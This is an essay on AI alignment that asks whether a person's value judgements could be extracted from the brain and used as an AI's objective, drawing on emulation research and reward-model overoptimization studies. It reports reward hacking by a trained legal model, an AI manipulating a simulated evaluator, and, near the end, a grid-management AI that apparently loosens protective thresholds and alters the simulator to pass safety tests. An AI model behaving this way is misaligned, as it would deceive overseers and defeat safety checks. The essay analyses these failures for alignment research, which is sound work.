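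Ku replies that the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states, but a brain refers to things outside it when we can best explain its reasoning by attributing to it thoughts such as "the cause of this sensation". The meaning of such a thought is a rule for what it picks out in each possible world. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are different rules, even though they may pick out the same animals in our world. So Ines's brain would fix the rule for "my friend", and the world would determine whom it picked out. An AI would still have to find that person in its own world model.

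This answer works well for Ines's thoughts about her friend, which involve plenty of reasoning about causes, but less well for drives that work more like the thermostat. A circuit that responds to sweetness fires for both sugar and artificial sweetener, and nothing in the circuit shows which it is "for". Ku could say it is for the sensation of sweetness, but then an AI could satisfy the drive with the pill that feels like dinner, unless Ines's higher-order standards ruled that out.

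The same commenter then asked for whom Ku's explanations would be better. Someone who could calculate the behaviour of every neuron in Ines's brain from the laws of physics could predict which button she pressed without referring to her beliefs or desires. People find those terms useful because they can't do the calculation. Ku's criteria favour short descriptions, and a short description of Ines might well mention preferences. But the scheme also has to weigh brevity against charity and ambition, and nothing in Ines's brain determines how much each should count.

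The commenter suggested telling such a calculator to model people by their own standards for what counts as a belief or a desire. That's attractive because it leaves the final say to Ines. Yet Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change how people describe their own values. If Ines called Y a weakness after being asked about her friends, but a harmless pleasure after being asked about her week at work, a perfect scan would record both answers, and somebody would still have to choose between them.

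## Can evaluation be separated from the rest of a person's thinking, or must the whole brain be copied?

Even if everyone agreed which of Ines's answers should count, an extractor would still have to decide how much of her brain to take. Her value-assessment may depend so heavily on her concepts, memories and reasoning that nobody could remove it intact. This dependence, or entanglement, comes in degrees. The evaluator might be a small circuit with a few inputs if there is little entanglement, but if there is a lot, it includes nearly everything she thinks with, and copying it would amount to whole-brain emulation.

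### An argument about emulated minds

Steven Byrnes and John Wentworth took opposite sides on this question in 2022, in the comments on one of Byrnes's essays. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, explains that he hopes to understand agents through natural abstractions. These are concepts that very different minds would find useful, because the same information turns up in many places in the world. One of his examples is daytime. If it's bright outside your house, it's probably bright outside your office too, and "daytime" is what such measurements have in common.

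Byrnes imagined that he had never heard of an em, a mind that runs on a computer as a whole-brain emulation. In his scenario, someone knocks on his door, says she knows how to make ems, and asks his permission to make them. He has to decide whether he cares about their welfare. He would look at the question from several angles, compare ems with things he already knew about, and perhaps read some philosophy. Most of all, he would watch his own reactions to see which thoughts about ems made him care.

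Byrnes thought an AI could do all this if it had human-like innate drives. But anyone who could build that AI would arguably have solved the alignment problem already. Wentworth replied that the AI didn't need such drives and only had to model human reasoning well enough to work out what value people would give to an em. He didn't want it to reason like a human about other subjects, because he expected that to lead to some catastrophically stupid mistake.

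Byrnes doubted that anyone could separate evaluation from the rest of a person's thinking. In his view, deciding whether you care about ems (emulated brains) involves the same mental activities as making sense of a confusing topic or proving a theorem. Wentworth conceded that the activities might overlap heavily. He still expected, "weakly, not confidently", that some part of human thinking generates values, is separable from the rest, and could work with concepts that aren't specifically human.

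Neither of them cited experiments. Brain damage ruined the patient EVR's decisions but spared his intelligence, which suggests that much of reasoning can survive when evaluation fails. The case for extraction needs evidence from the opposite kind of patient, someone who can no longer think through a confusing topic but still judges new things as well as before. It's hard to see how such a patient could judge ems, since she would first have to understand what they are.

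Values also seem to affect thinking from the start. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that intelligence requires attention to what is relevant, and that people identify what is relevant through aspects of situations they have associated with value in the past. If Ines hears about ems and first wonders whether they get lonely, her values have influenced which question she asks. Copying only the part of her brain that makes the final judgment would leave out that influence.

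### Would the AI around the evaluator have anything to do?

Byrnes also objected to the overall design. Wentworth's plan sounded to him like writing a complete human-like AI, labelling it a "subroutine", and building an outer AI that could ask it questions. If the subroutine never wanted to do anything bad or stupid, the outer AI would be redundant. If it sometimes did, the outer AI might not be able to recognise the mistake and stop it.

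Wentworth answered with an example from an earlier essay, *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*. Someone asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that he can build in his garage. The design works, he shares the plans, and soon everyone has clean power. But he never thought to ask whether people could easily turn the generator into a bomb. They can, and he would have learned this by asking the model. Wentworth agreed that the language model wasn't essential to the story, because an inventor working alone could make the same mistake. In both cases, the person's values are fine, but he didn't ask the right question about how the world works.

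Byrnes's two alternatives leave out this case. Suppose Ines's evaluator gives 100 to a world with cheap fusion power and −1,000 to a world where anyone can make a nuclear bomb. If the outer AI describes the fusion generator as its inventor would, the evaluator returns 100. If the outer AI predicts an 80% chance that people will discover how to make the bomb, it can get scores for both worlds and weight them by probability: 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × (−1,000) = −780. The evaluator's scores aren't stupid, and the outer AI isn't redundant, because it supplies knowledge about fusion that the evaluator lacks.

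Byrnes replied that inventors could reduce such mistakes in ordinary ways, such as training courses and teams who look for ways to misuse a design. Byrnes also argued that any AI might overlook something, since none will be omniscient, and that an AI with human-like instincts could be less prone to wishful thinking than most people, as some people already are. Wentworth answered that a system's ability to notice problems has to grow along with its ability to build things. If an AI can design machines far beyond human understanding, something equally capable has to check what those machines will do.

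Wentworth's argument is stronger on this point, but the example is an easy one for him. Ines already has the concept of a bomb, so the outer AI only has to provide a fact. Ems are harder because she has no settled concept to attach the facts to. Even if the outer AI told her evaluator everything about how an em works, the evaluator would still have to do the thinking that Byrnes described. So the fusion example supports separating a person's values from her factual knowledge, but it doesn't show that they can be separated from her ability to make sense of something new.

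### Values about things in one's own head

Wentworth himself described another obstacle to separation in *The Pointers Problem*. People mostly care about things they infer rather than sense directly. Ines infers from the light reaching her eyes that there is a table and a friend who is enjoying himself. Statisticians call such inferred quantities latent variables. Her values apply to the latent variables in her own world model, so an AI with a different world model needs to know which parts of its model correspond to those variables.

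An AI can't rely only on a person's judgments of what she sees, because she also cares about things she may never see. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. One world contains a genocide that the pictures don't show, so he ranks that world as high as the others. If a few of the pictures include news reports of mass graves and he ranks those low, the AI may learn that he objects to genocide only when it gets into the news. But he wants people to be safe whether or not he ever finds out. He may also hope that someone who went missing ten years ago is living happily, although he'll probably never know.

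Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures doesn't help much, because they can't predict all the consequences and some actions don't fit their world model. Someone who lived centuries before genetics, for example, had no concept of editing a gene.

People sometimes care about things that don't exist. Suppose someone wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. No arrangement of the real world counts as a happy ghost. If the AI uses her world model, it will make false predictions, but its own model contains no ghosts for her values to evaluate.

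Wentworth assumes that neither the AI nor its designers can look directly at the person's model. Extraction would remove that limitation, since a good enough scan might find the pattern of brain activity that represents Ines's friend. But the same pattern also occurs when she looks at a photograph of him or dreams about him, so the AI couldn't work out which thing in the world she cares about just by knowing what triggers the pattern.

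### A worked translation

The evaluator therefore needs a translator. Write $o'$ for an outcome in the AI's world model and $o$ for an outcome in Ines's. If $\phi(o \mid o')$ is the weight that the translator gives to describing $o'$ as $o$, the AI's score for $o'$ is

$$\sum_o \phi(o \mid o')\,E(o)$$

Suppose somebody scanned the brain of Ines's friend before he died, and the AI could run an emulation of him. Her world model contains "my friend is alive and well", which her evaluator scores at 10, and "my friend is dead and a machine is imitating him", which it scores at −10. The AI's model contains neither, only a very detailed description of a computer. If the translator puts 90% of the weight on "alive and well" and the rest on the other description, the score is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8, and the AI starts the emulation. If it puts only 10% on "alive and well", the score is −8, and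 the AI leaves the emulation off.

The AI could know every physical fact about the computer in both cases. The weights represent how well Ines's old concepts fit something new, and further measurements might not change them. So the person who built the translator has decided whether the emulation is Ines's friend, a decision the evaluator was supposed to make.

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) tried to define a translator that an AI could find automatically. An ontology is the set of things that exist in an agent's model. One of de Blanc's examples is an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. When the agent learns quantum physics, in which atoms aren't fundamental or even clearly defined, it can no longer tell from its goal what to do.

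De Blanc's solution is to look for a translation that preserves predictions. Let $T_0^x$ describe how the state of the world changes after action $x$ according to the old model, and $T_1^x$ the same for the new one. Let $\phi$ translate new states into old ones and $\phi^{-1}$ translate them back. He wants

$$\phi^{-1}\, T_0^x\, \phi \approx T_1^x$$

This means if the agent translates its situation into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts. The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should predict the same observations.

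He tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares and wants to stand on the right-hand one. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers there are five squares. A simple search, run ten times from random starting points, found a translation that matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one. It matched the new middle square about equally to the old corridor's two inner squares. The agent's goal then became the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

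De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it would take far too much computation for a large model. It also has trouble with Ines's friend, because her two descriptions predict much the same conversations with him. Some of their other predictions differ, since a living friend needs food and a machine needs electricity, but that isn't why she prefers one to the other. A translator that only preserved predictions might still decide between them by checking for a power supply. It would also give the same answer for her neighbour, even if he had quite different views about what makes someone the same person.

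Abram Demski, from whom Wentworth borrowed the problem's name, commented that nobody should impose a translation from outside. People have often discovered that something they valued wasn't real, and they have ways of adjusting. An AI should learn how people *endorse* handling such discoveries, which may differ from how they actually handle them. Wentworth said this made a lot of sense. It's a good answer, but it's discouraging for extraction because Ines's way of adjusting must now be copied too. That presumably consists of drawing analogies, reading philosophy and noticing her reactions, as Byrnes said.

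Natural abstractions may make many translations easy. An alien could recognise trees, because seeing one tree helps it predict what others are like. Wentworth also expects that people could understand new concepts that an AI develops, just as someone raised in a desert could understand snow after seeing it. Byrnes finds it amazing that programs can learn to translate between languages without translated examples, and takes this as a faint hint that two world models with similar structure probably describe the same things.

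His main worry is that an AI will change the world, so its concepts have to pick out the right things in every future it might bring about, as well as in the present. Even "daytime" becomes ambiguous on a space station that circles the Earth every ninety minutes, where it could mean that the sun is shining on the station or that the crew are awake. On the ground the two usually go together, so people have never needed to decide which they meant.

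### How large would the extract have to be?

A small extract, such as the value cells in Ines's orbitofrontal cortex, can't evaluate unfamiliar outcomes, because it relies on the rest of her brain to work out what they are and what matters about them. To evaluate them, the extract would also have to include her concepts, general knowledge and ability to reason, which make up most of her mind.

Even if evaluation requires most of a person's mind, it may not require most of her brain. In 2009, Frederico Azevedo and colleagues estimated that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, of which about 69 billion are in the cerebellum. A few people have been born without a cerebellum, and they can talk and reason, although many of them have difficulties with both. An extract without a cerebellum could therefore omit four fifths of the neurons and might still judge outcomes fairly well, but it would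 need the other 17 billion, so it would hardly be a separate component.

An intermediate extract might escape the dilemma, such as one that contains only a person's basic values and leaves the AI to derive the others. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx notes that people care about far more than they can show through their actions, so an AI has to predict most of their values from a small sample. He argues that this is possible because some values generate others. For example, Ines values an umbrella because she doesn't want to get wet. If getting soaked is worth −2 to her and an umbrella prevents it nine times out of ten, an AI can calculate that taking one in the rain is worth 1.8, without extracting her opinion of umbrellas from her brain.

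This could work for many new technologies. An AI could predict how a medicine that stops ageing would affect the birth rate, inheritance and the price of flats, and the extract would only have to score those effects. But someone has to determine which values are basic. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* claims that organisms judge good and bad through many mechanisms that evolved at different times and respond to different contexts, and that these don't combine into a single utility function. If that's right, a short list of basic values may not exist. The method also has trouble with ems, because Ines has to decide whether they are the kind of thing that matters, not whether they are a means to something else she wants.

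Another possibility is a small evaluator that recognizes the cases it can't judge well and leaves them to Ines. Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that an AI could detect such cases. Its estimates might be very uncertain, or its prediction errors might flip between positive and negative as it considers different sides of the same plan, much as people go back and forth when they feel torn. He has no good answer for what the AI should do next. If it rejects every plan it is unsure about, it may never do anything, and its programmers will be tempted to make it less cautious until it does. If it stops and asks, it has to explain its thoughts to someone who may lack the concepts to understand them.

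This seems the most practical of the intermediate designs, because a mistake would often lead the AI to ask a question instead of acting. It would suit an AI that helps people choose flats. But an AI that plans for a world without work would be unsure most of the time, so Ines would end up doing the evaluating herself.

Another option is to copy how a brain learns without copying what it has learned. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, Byrnes says that understanding the brain well enough to build something similar is far easier than understanding it completely. He compares it to knowing how to train an image-recognition network. A learning method with human-like drives might be small, and an AI that used it could come to understand ems. But this is the same as the social-instinct AI, whose values would depend on its own life rather than on Ines's.

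Each of these designs avoids the dilemma only by giving up new kinds of beings, independence from Ines, or Ines's own values. This doesn't prove that a compact evaluator is impossible. Nobody has measured how much of a brain a person needs to judge something new, and it might be less than Byrnes expects.

### Copying the whole brain

If nobody can separate the evaluator from the rest of the brain, someone might copy the whole brain instead. The usual plan for whole-brain emulation starts with a preserved brain. Machines cut it into slices less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick and image each one with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them.

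To turn a connectome into a working simulation, researchers have to work out how strong each connection is, whether it excites or inhibits the next cell, and how it changes with learning. They also have to include chemicals that spread between cells, and give the simulation a body and some surroundings, since a brain without input soon stops behaving normally. They then need recordings from living brains to check that the simulation behaves like a real brain. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli and colleagues, divides the field into recording activity, mapping structure and building simulations, and progress in one doesn't guarantee progress in the others.

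The roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, is the clearest example of this. John White and colleagues published its connectome in 1986, but decades later researchers still couldn't simulate a worm that did everything a real one does. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues activated a living worm's neurons one at a time and watched how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. They found that signals didn't spread as the wiring predicted, which is one reason the connectome wasn't enough. This was partly because neurons also release chemicals that travel outside the mapped connections. This could be a particular problem for copying values, because dopamine and the hormones that control hunger also act at a distance.

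Simulations of the fly brain have given better results. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simulation in which every neuron followed the same simple rule, adding up its inputs and firing when the total was high enough. When they activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons would respond and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. They confirmed some of its predictions in living flies.

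Still, the simulation covered only brief reactions and did not include hunger. A real fly loses interest in sugar after a large meal, which is about the simplest change in value there is, and the model could not represent it. In 2025, researchers released maps that also covered the fly's nerve cord, which controls its legs and wings. These maps should help with simulating a whole animal, but they don't provide the missing chemistry.

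The largest detailed wiring map from a mouse covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The whole brain is several hundred times larger. The MICrONS project published the map in April 2025, and it includes about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. The team had already recorded activity from about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos, so researchers can compare what the cells did with how they are connected. A related project trained an artificial network on such recordings and used it to predict how neurons would respond to kinds of images that weren't in its training data. Researchers may therefore be able to reproduce what cells do, at least in the visual cortex, without copying the biological mechanism.

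A human brain is far bigger. In 2024, researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex that took up 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 million gigabytes. At the same resolution, a map of the 3.6-cubic-centimetre value cluster from the pooled brain scans would take up about 5,000 petabytes, and a map of the whole brain, at roughly 1,200 cubic centimetres, would take up about 1.7 million petabytes. If the evaluator really were in that cluster, an extractor would have to map only 0.3% of the brain. That is why separation matters so much in practice, and why it would be disappointing if Byrnes were right.

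### What would extraction add to an emulation?

An emulation of Ines would already contain her evaluator, so anyone who wanted her judgement of an outcome could describe that outcome to the emulation and get an answer. Unlike a small extract, the emulation could also ask questions, such as who would get the medicine that stops ageing.

The emulation would also be the best place to attempt extraction. Researchers could ask the emulated Ines a question, restore her to her earlier state and ask again in different words. They could switch off one part after another and check whether her judgements changed. By removing everything that made no difference, they might arrive at an evaluator without understanding it. Their test questions would have to cover strange cases as well as dinners, because otherwise the researchers would remove parts that she needs only for thinking about ems.

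One reason to separate evaluation from the rest of the brain is that a smaller evaluator would need less computation than a full emulation. Running at the brain's speed, the emulation would take ten seconds per plan, as Ines does in the scanner. Running a thousand times faster, it could rate a million plans in under three hours, but a smaller evaluator would still need less computation. Another reason is that the emulation would also copy whatever keeps Ines on the sofa.

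The strongest reason to separate evaluation from the rest of the mind is moral. An emulation of Ines's whole brain might be conscious, and it would remember being her. It could be bored or frightened, and might reasonably refuse to spend months rating plans. Resetting it after each question would prevent boredom, but if an emulation is a person, this could mean creating a million people who each exist for ten seconds. An evaluator that wasn't a person would avoid the problem. But if judging new things takes most of a mind, an extract good enough to replace Ines may deserve as much moral concern as a complete emulation.

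### Defining a goal by what an emulated person would conclude

Paul Christiano proposed a way to use an emulation without building one. His *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) uses what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, in which designers specify how to determine an AI's goal instead of specifying the goal itself. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* summarises the idea by defining the utility of a world as how good a person would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection.

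Christiano's more precise version starts with a mathematical model of one person's brain and places the person in an imaginary environment with enormous computing power and as much time as she needs. She can study moral philosophy for centuries or build tools to help her think. Whatever she eventually settles on defines the AI's utility function. Christiano thought this was the first precise goal that wouldn't *obviously* lead to something terrible, but he didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

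The AI wouldn't have to run the emulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares the definition to "the number of primes less than $2^{2^{100}}$", which is exact although nobody can calculate it. Mathematicians can still say a lot about that number, and an AI might be able to say a lot about Ines. For instance, it could be fairly sure that a century of reflection wouldn't lead her to want everyone poisoned.

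If this worked, nobody would need to locate her values, label her neurons or separate evaluation from reasoning. The imaginary Ines would use her whole mind and deal with ems and ghosts as she thought best. That makes this approach almost the opposite of AprilSR's suggestion. It also requires much less legibility, since a model of a brain can be accurate even if nobody understands it.

*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objected that Christiano had left the difficult part to imaginary people. It favoured a more direct programme: neuroscientists identify the human decision procedure, theorists idealise it by its own standards, and engineers give the resulting utility function to an AI. This is close to what extraction proposes. A commenter on Christiano's essay similarly complained that people might as well solve the problem now as leave it to simulations and hardware that don't exist.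 The reply was that the hardware isn't necessary, because an AI that starts out weak could adopt the definition as its goal and reason about it better as it improved.

The direct programme would be easier to check, since people could inspect each step before relying on it. But it requires finding a decision procedure in the brain and recognising its standards, which is where Armstrong and Mindermann's problem arises. Christiano's definition postpones the philosophy until someone has had centuries to think about it, which is an advantage for people who expect powerful AI soon.

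Other objections concern what an AI would do with such a goal. It might decide that it couldn't guess Ines's conclusions well enough and use vast resources to calculate them. It might also try to influence the imaginary Ines to choose a goal that was easy to achieve. Defenders of the idea replied that her environment should take no input from the AI. Christiano later said that his main concern was whether an AI capable of gaining power could reason about such an abstract definition at all. A smaller concern was that the definition relies on decisions made in circumstances very unlike any that real people have experienced.

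Someone would also have to decide what goes into the model, and according to *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, each of these decisions is partly ethical. The blog's author is less charitable and thinks less clearly when he is hungry, so perhaps the model should leave hunger out. But being able to suffer from hunger may be part of why people feel for others who are starving. Without it, the imaginary Ines might reason more calmly for several centuries and end up caring less about famine. Designers who kept hunger in the model would have to decide how often she eats.

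## Would a copied evaluator still judge well when an AI optimises for its approval?

Suppose the extraction works, and an AI receives an evaluator that scores every outcome just as Ines would. The copy will include her mistakes, which are cases where the score she gives an outcome when she hears about it differs from the value she would put on it if she understood it fully and had time to think. Ines makes few serious mistakes about dinners and flats, because she has years of practice with them and has lived with the results. She has no practice with most of what a powerful AI could bring about. As with the one faulty plan in ten thousand, an AI that picks the highest scores will tend to find the outcomes she overrates.

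### The best of a thousand plans

Give each plan a true value $X$ and an error $Z$. Let both be independent standard normal variables, which means that they follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The AI sees only the score

$$S = X + Z$$

and picks the highest of 1,000 plans. The variances add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Since $X$ and $Z$ have the same distribution, each contributes half of that on average. The winner is therefore worth about 2.3, and the other 2.3 is error.

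Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When both averages are 0,

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid S] = S \times \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

If Ines's errors varied twice as much as the true values, only a third of the winning score would be real.

This result is disappointing but not dangerous. A plan worth 2.3 is still a good choice, since a random plan is worth 0 on average and the best of the thousand is worth about 3.2. Searching further also helps: with a million plans, the winner scores about 6.9 and is worth about 3.4.

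The result changes if large errors are more common than they would be under the bell curve. Suppose Ines's errors are as before for 99% of plans, but the other 1% confuse her badly, and her errors on those have a standard deviation of 10.

| Plans compared | Winner's true value, ordinary errors only | Winner's score, 1% wild errors | Winner's true value, 1% wild errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
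| 100 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 15 | 0.2 |

With wild errors, the score keeps climbing while the true value rises a little and then falls almost to that of a random plan. In a thousand plans, about ten confuse Ines, and the most overrated of these usually scores higher than every plan she judges accurately.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a more general result about heavy-tailed errors, where a large total usually comes from one extreme term instead of two moderately large ones. In many such cases, the true value goes to zero as optimisation increases, but in others it grows without limit despite the errors. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.)

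So an imperfect evaluator doesn't have to fail. If Ines overrated every plan by exactly 3, she would still rank them correctly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this kind of example to argue that the effect of the errors depends on how they relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours. It cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, in which the true reward could rise steadily, fall from the start, rise and then fall, or fall and then recover.

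Whether a true value near zero would be a catastrophe depends on what zero stands for. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes two reference points. Baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the AI. Orthogonal value is what they would get from a course of events unrelated to human preferences, in which nothing preserved the benefits of past human effort. If the baseline is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0, a robot that knocks over a vase might leave people at 99, undoing 1% of what they had, while an AI that leaves them at 20 has undone 80%. A plan that has little to do with what anyone wants would mean a mediocre flat if Ines's AI is choosing flats, but could be a disaster if it is rearranging a country.

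### What happened to learned reward models

AI researchers have measured this problem in the reward models that companies use to train language models on human ratings. Human labels are expensive, so Gao and colleagues let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the humans. Smaller models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict its preferences. The researchers then used a small model to choose the best of $n$ answers and checked what the gold model thought of the winner. Its score rose at first and later fell, following

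$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would normally write, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small model. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. At twice that distance, all the improvement has gone. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

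Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike any the small model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep scoring longer answers higher when the extra length no longer helps. Ordinary noise can't explain the fall, because with noise alone a higher score always means a higher expected value. Larger reward models and more data both reduced the fall.

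More data may help only slowly, though. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the *logarithm* of the number of comparisons. They explain this with a model much like the one for Ines's plans, in which the true values of answers are independent normal variables and comparisons partly reveal their order. In the most favourable version of that model, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the upper limit on improvement by only about 37%. A plain logarithm fitted the results for the smallest reward models almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but the returns diminish quickly either way.

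The decline can also begin early. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a language model trained in legal reasoning with a flawed reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step training run, its average reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end, its accuracy on a larger set was 43 percentage points lower than before training. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon, so a person skimming them might well have thought it was improving.

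Developers can collect new ratings as the model changes and retrain the reward model on them. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows the decline, but each round brings a smaller gain. An evaluator copied from Ines on a single day wouldn't get even this help unless she kept rating plans.

All of this applies directly to a network that learns to predict Ines's brain recordings, since such a network is also a reward model. It is weaker evidence against a faithful copy of her evaluator. In these experiments the gold model is right by definition, and only the models trained to imitate it fail. A perfect extraction would give the AI the equivalent of the gold model. Whether it would still judge well depends on whether Ines's own evaluator badly misjudges some inputs. The experiments don't test this, since Gao and colleagues say that they leave out any mismatch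 between the labels and what people really want.

### Images made for a brain

Vision experiments offer some evidence about originals rather than copies, because researchers searched for inputs that affect real brains. In 2019 Carlos Ponce, Will Xiao and colleagues recorded from cells in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, which responds to objects and faces. A computer generated a batch of pictures, kept those that made a cell fire most, and recombined them to make the next batch. After many rounds, the pictures often excited the cell more than photographs did. Some looked like animals or people the monkey knew, and others looked like nothing in particular.

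In a related experiment published the same year, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used an artificial network that predicted activity in V4, an earlier visual area, to design images meant to excite particular sites in monkeys' brains. On average, these images produced roughly 40% more activity than natural images.

In 2023 Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and DiCarlo used artificial networks to change what people reported seeing. Small changes to a photograph can make an ordinary network mistake one kind of object for another, but people usually still see the original object. The researchers instead designed the changes using networks trained to resist such changes. Many people then put the altered photographs in the wrong category, and the researchers could often choose which one.

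An AI that used an extracted evaluator would have a much easier search than any of these researchers had. They had to keep a monkey's attention, or use a rough model of the brain and hope that the images would also work on a real brain. The AI would have an exact copy of the evaluator and could test millions of inputs on it without its attention lapsing.

But a cell's strong response to a strange picture isn't necessarily a mistake. Nobody knows exactly what each cell is meant to signal, and some of the pictures that Ponce and colleagues produced were sensible exaggerations of things the monkey had seen. The study by Gaziv and colleagues is better evidence of error, because people gave wrong answers. But it tested object recognition, which takes a fraction of a second, whereas Ines could spend a week thinking about the medicine that stops ageing, and ask other people about it.

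Animal behaviour provides an example closer to value. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food. Around 1950, Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck found that chicks pecked even more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. The chicks had evolved to respond to gulls, and preferring a rod had never put them at a disadvantage. Because this response is innate, it is better evidence about copying Ines's reward circuits than about copying her considered judgements.

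A search could therefore plausibly push parts of Ines's evaluator beyond anything in ordinary life. The vision experiments can't show how large the resulting errors would be, or how many she would correct by thinking. Researchers could study this by recording value cells in monkeys while a computer searches for the drink mixtures that make the cells fire most. If the monkeys chose the winning mixture once and then refused it, the cells would have fired more than its value to the monkeys warranted.

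### Turner's argument against maximising a score

In 2022 Alex Turner argued that nobody should build an AI that tries to maximise an evaluator's output. He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version, the boy comes to value working hard. In the other, he values doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard, which he judges by consulting a mental model of her. At first the two boys behave the same way. As the second boy gets cleverer, he notices that the model gives higher ratings to plans involving a gym teacher his mother is attracted to, so he spends more time near the teacher. Eventually he finds an odd sequence of actions that the model rates in the millions, and he stops studying.

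The second boy searches for plans that score well according to his model of his mother, and that is enough to make him look for the model's mistakes, even though he never tricks his real mother. An AI that sends every possible plan to Ines's extracted evaluator and chooses the one with the highest score would likewise be looking for the evaluator's mistakes. Turner thinks this problem would arise even if the goal were as simple as planting flowers. If he's right, the problem comes from maximising the score rather than from the complexity of human values, so a more faithful evaluator would help less than its makers hoped.

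Rohin Shah replied that every way of aligning an AI carries a similar risk. People supply information about what is good, something in the process distorts it slightly, and a capable AI then chooses plans using the distorted version. For example, the first boy might have learned to value difficulty instead of hard work, and might take harder and harder courses until he failed them all. Shah also pointed out that an evaluator only has to be good enough that the AI using it can't find and exploit its errors.

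Turner answers that people use their values to guide their search for plans, rather than searching for plans that exploit flaws in those values. If Ines cares about her friend, she won't look for ways to become falsely convinced that he is happy, and she will avoid a plan if she notices it would have that effect. The second boy would look for such a plan. Imperfect values can therefore still lead to reasonable behaviour, because the person who has them isn't looking for the cases where they fail.

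Turner's first boy seems safer, but Shah reasonably asks how anyone would produce him. Extraction promises to copy a value that already exists, but it leaves the planning to a machine, and a person's values also affect which plans occur to her. In an example from the same debate, an animal welfare campaigner and a businessman would think of different plans before either compared any. Ines is partly protected because she has never considered most of the plans that would fool her, and copying her evaluator would not copy that protection.

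### Searching less, and doubting high scores

An obvious remedy is to limit the AI's search for high-scoring outputs. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model produces two reasonable outputs 49% of the time each and a third, worse one 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward ranks the two common outputs correctly but scores the rare, worst one highest.

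Choosing at random gives an average acceptability of 0.74. If the model generates five outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward, the average rises to 0.84. If it generates a hundred, the average falls to 0.47, because they will probably include the bad output, which always gets the highest reward.

Jessica Taylor's quantiliser uses this more systematically. It starts with a set of plans that people consider fairly safe, such as things a person might actually do, and picks at random from the top-scoring tenth instead of taking the best. In the example with 1,000 plans and 1% wild errors, this would give an average true value of about 1.2, compared with 0.2 for the highest-scoring plan. The average harm is also at most ten times what it would be if the plan were chosen at random from the whole set. That limit is reassuring only if the original set was very safe, and a set of ordinary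 human plans may contain nothing clever enough to be worth building an AI for.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a version of the same idea, called Goldilocks' Law. Under its assumptions, a capable enough AI causes a catastrophe if it maximises almost any fixed measure of outcomes, but optimising some measure by a limited amount would be better than doing nothing. In one of the paper's examples, an AI manages software for an electricity grid and aims to reduce power cuts. A weak AI could hardly get its code accepted. A very capable one might loosen the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then change the simulator so that its code still passes the safety tests. Developers can't use the theorem to work out where to stop between these two levels of capability.

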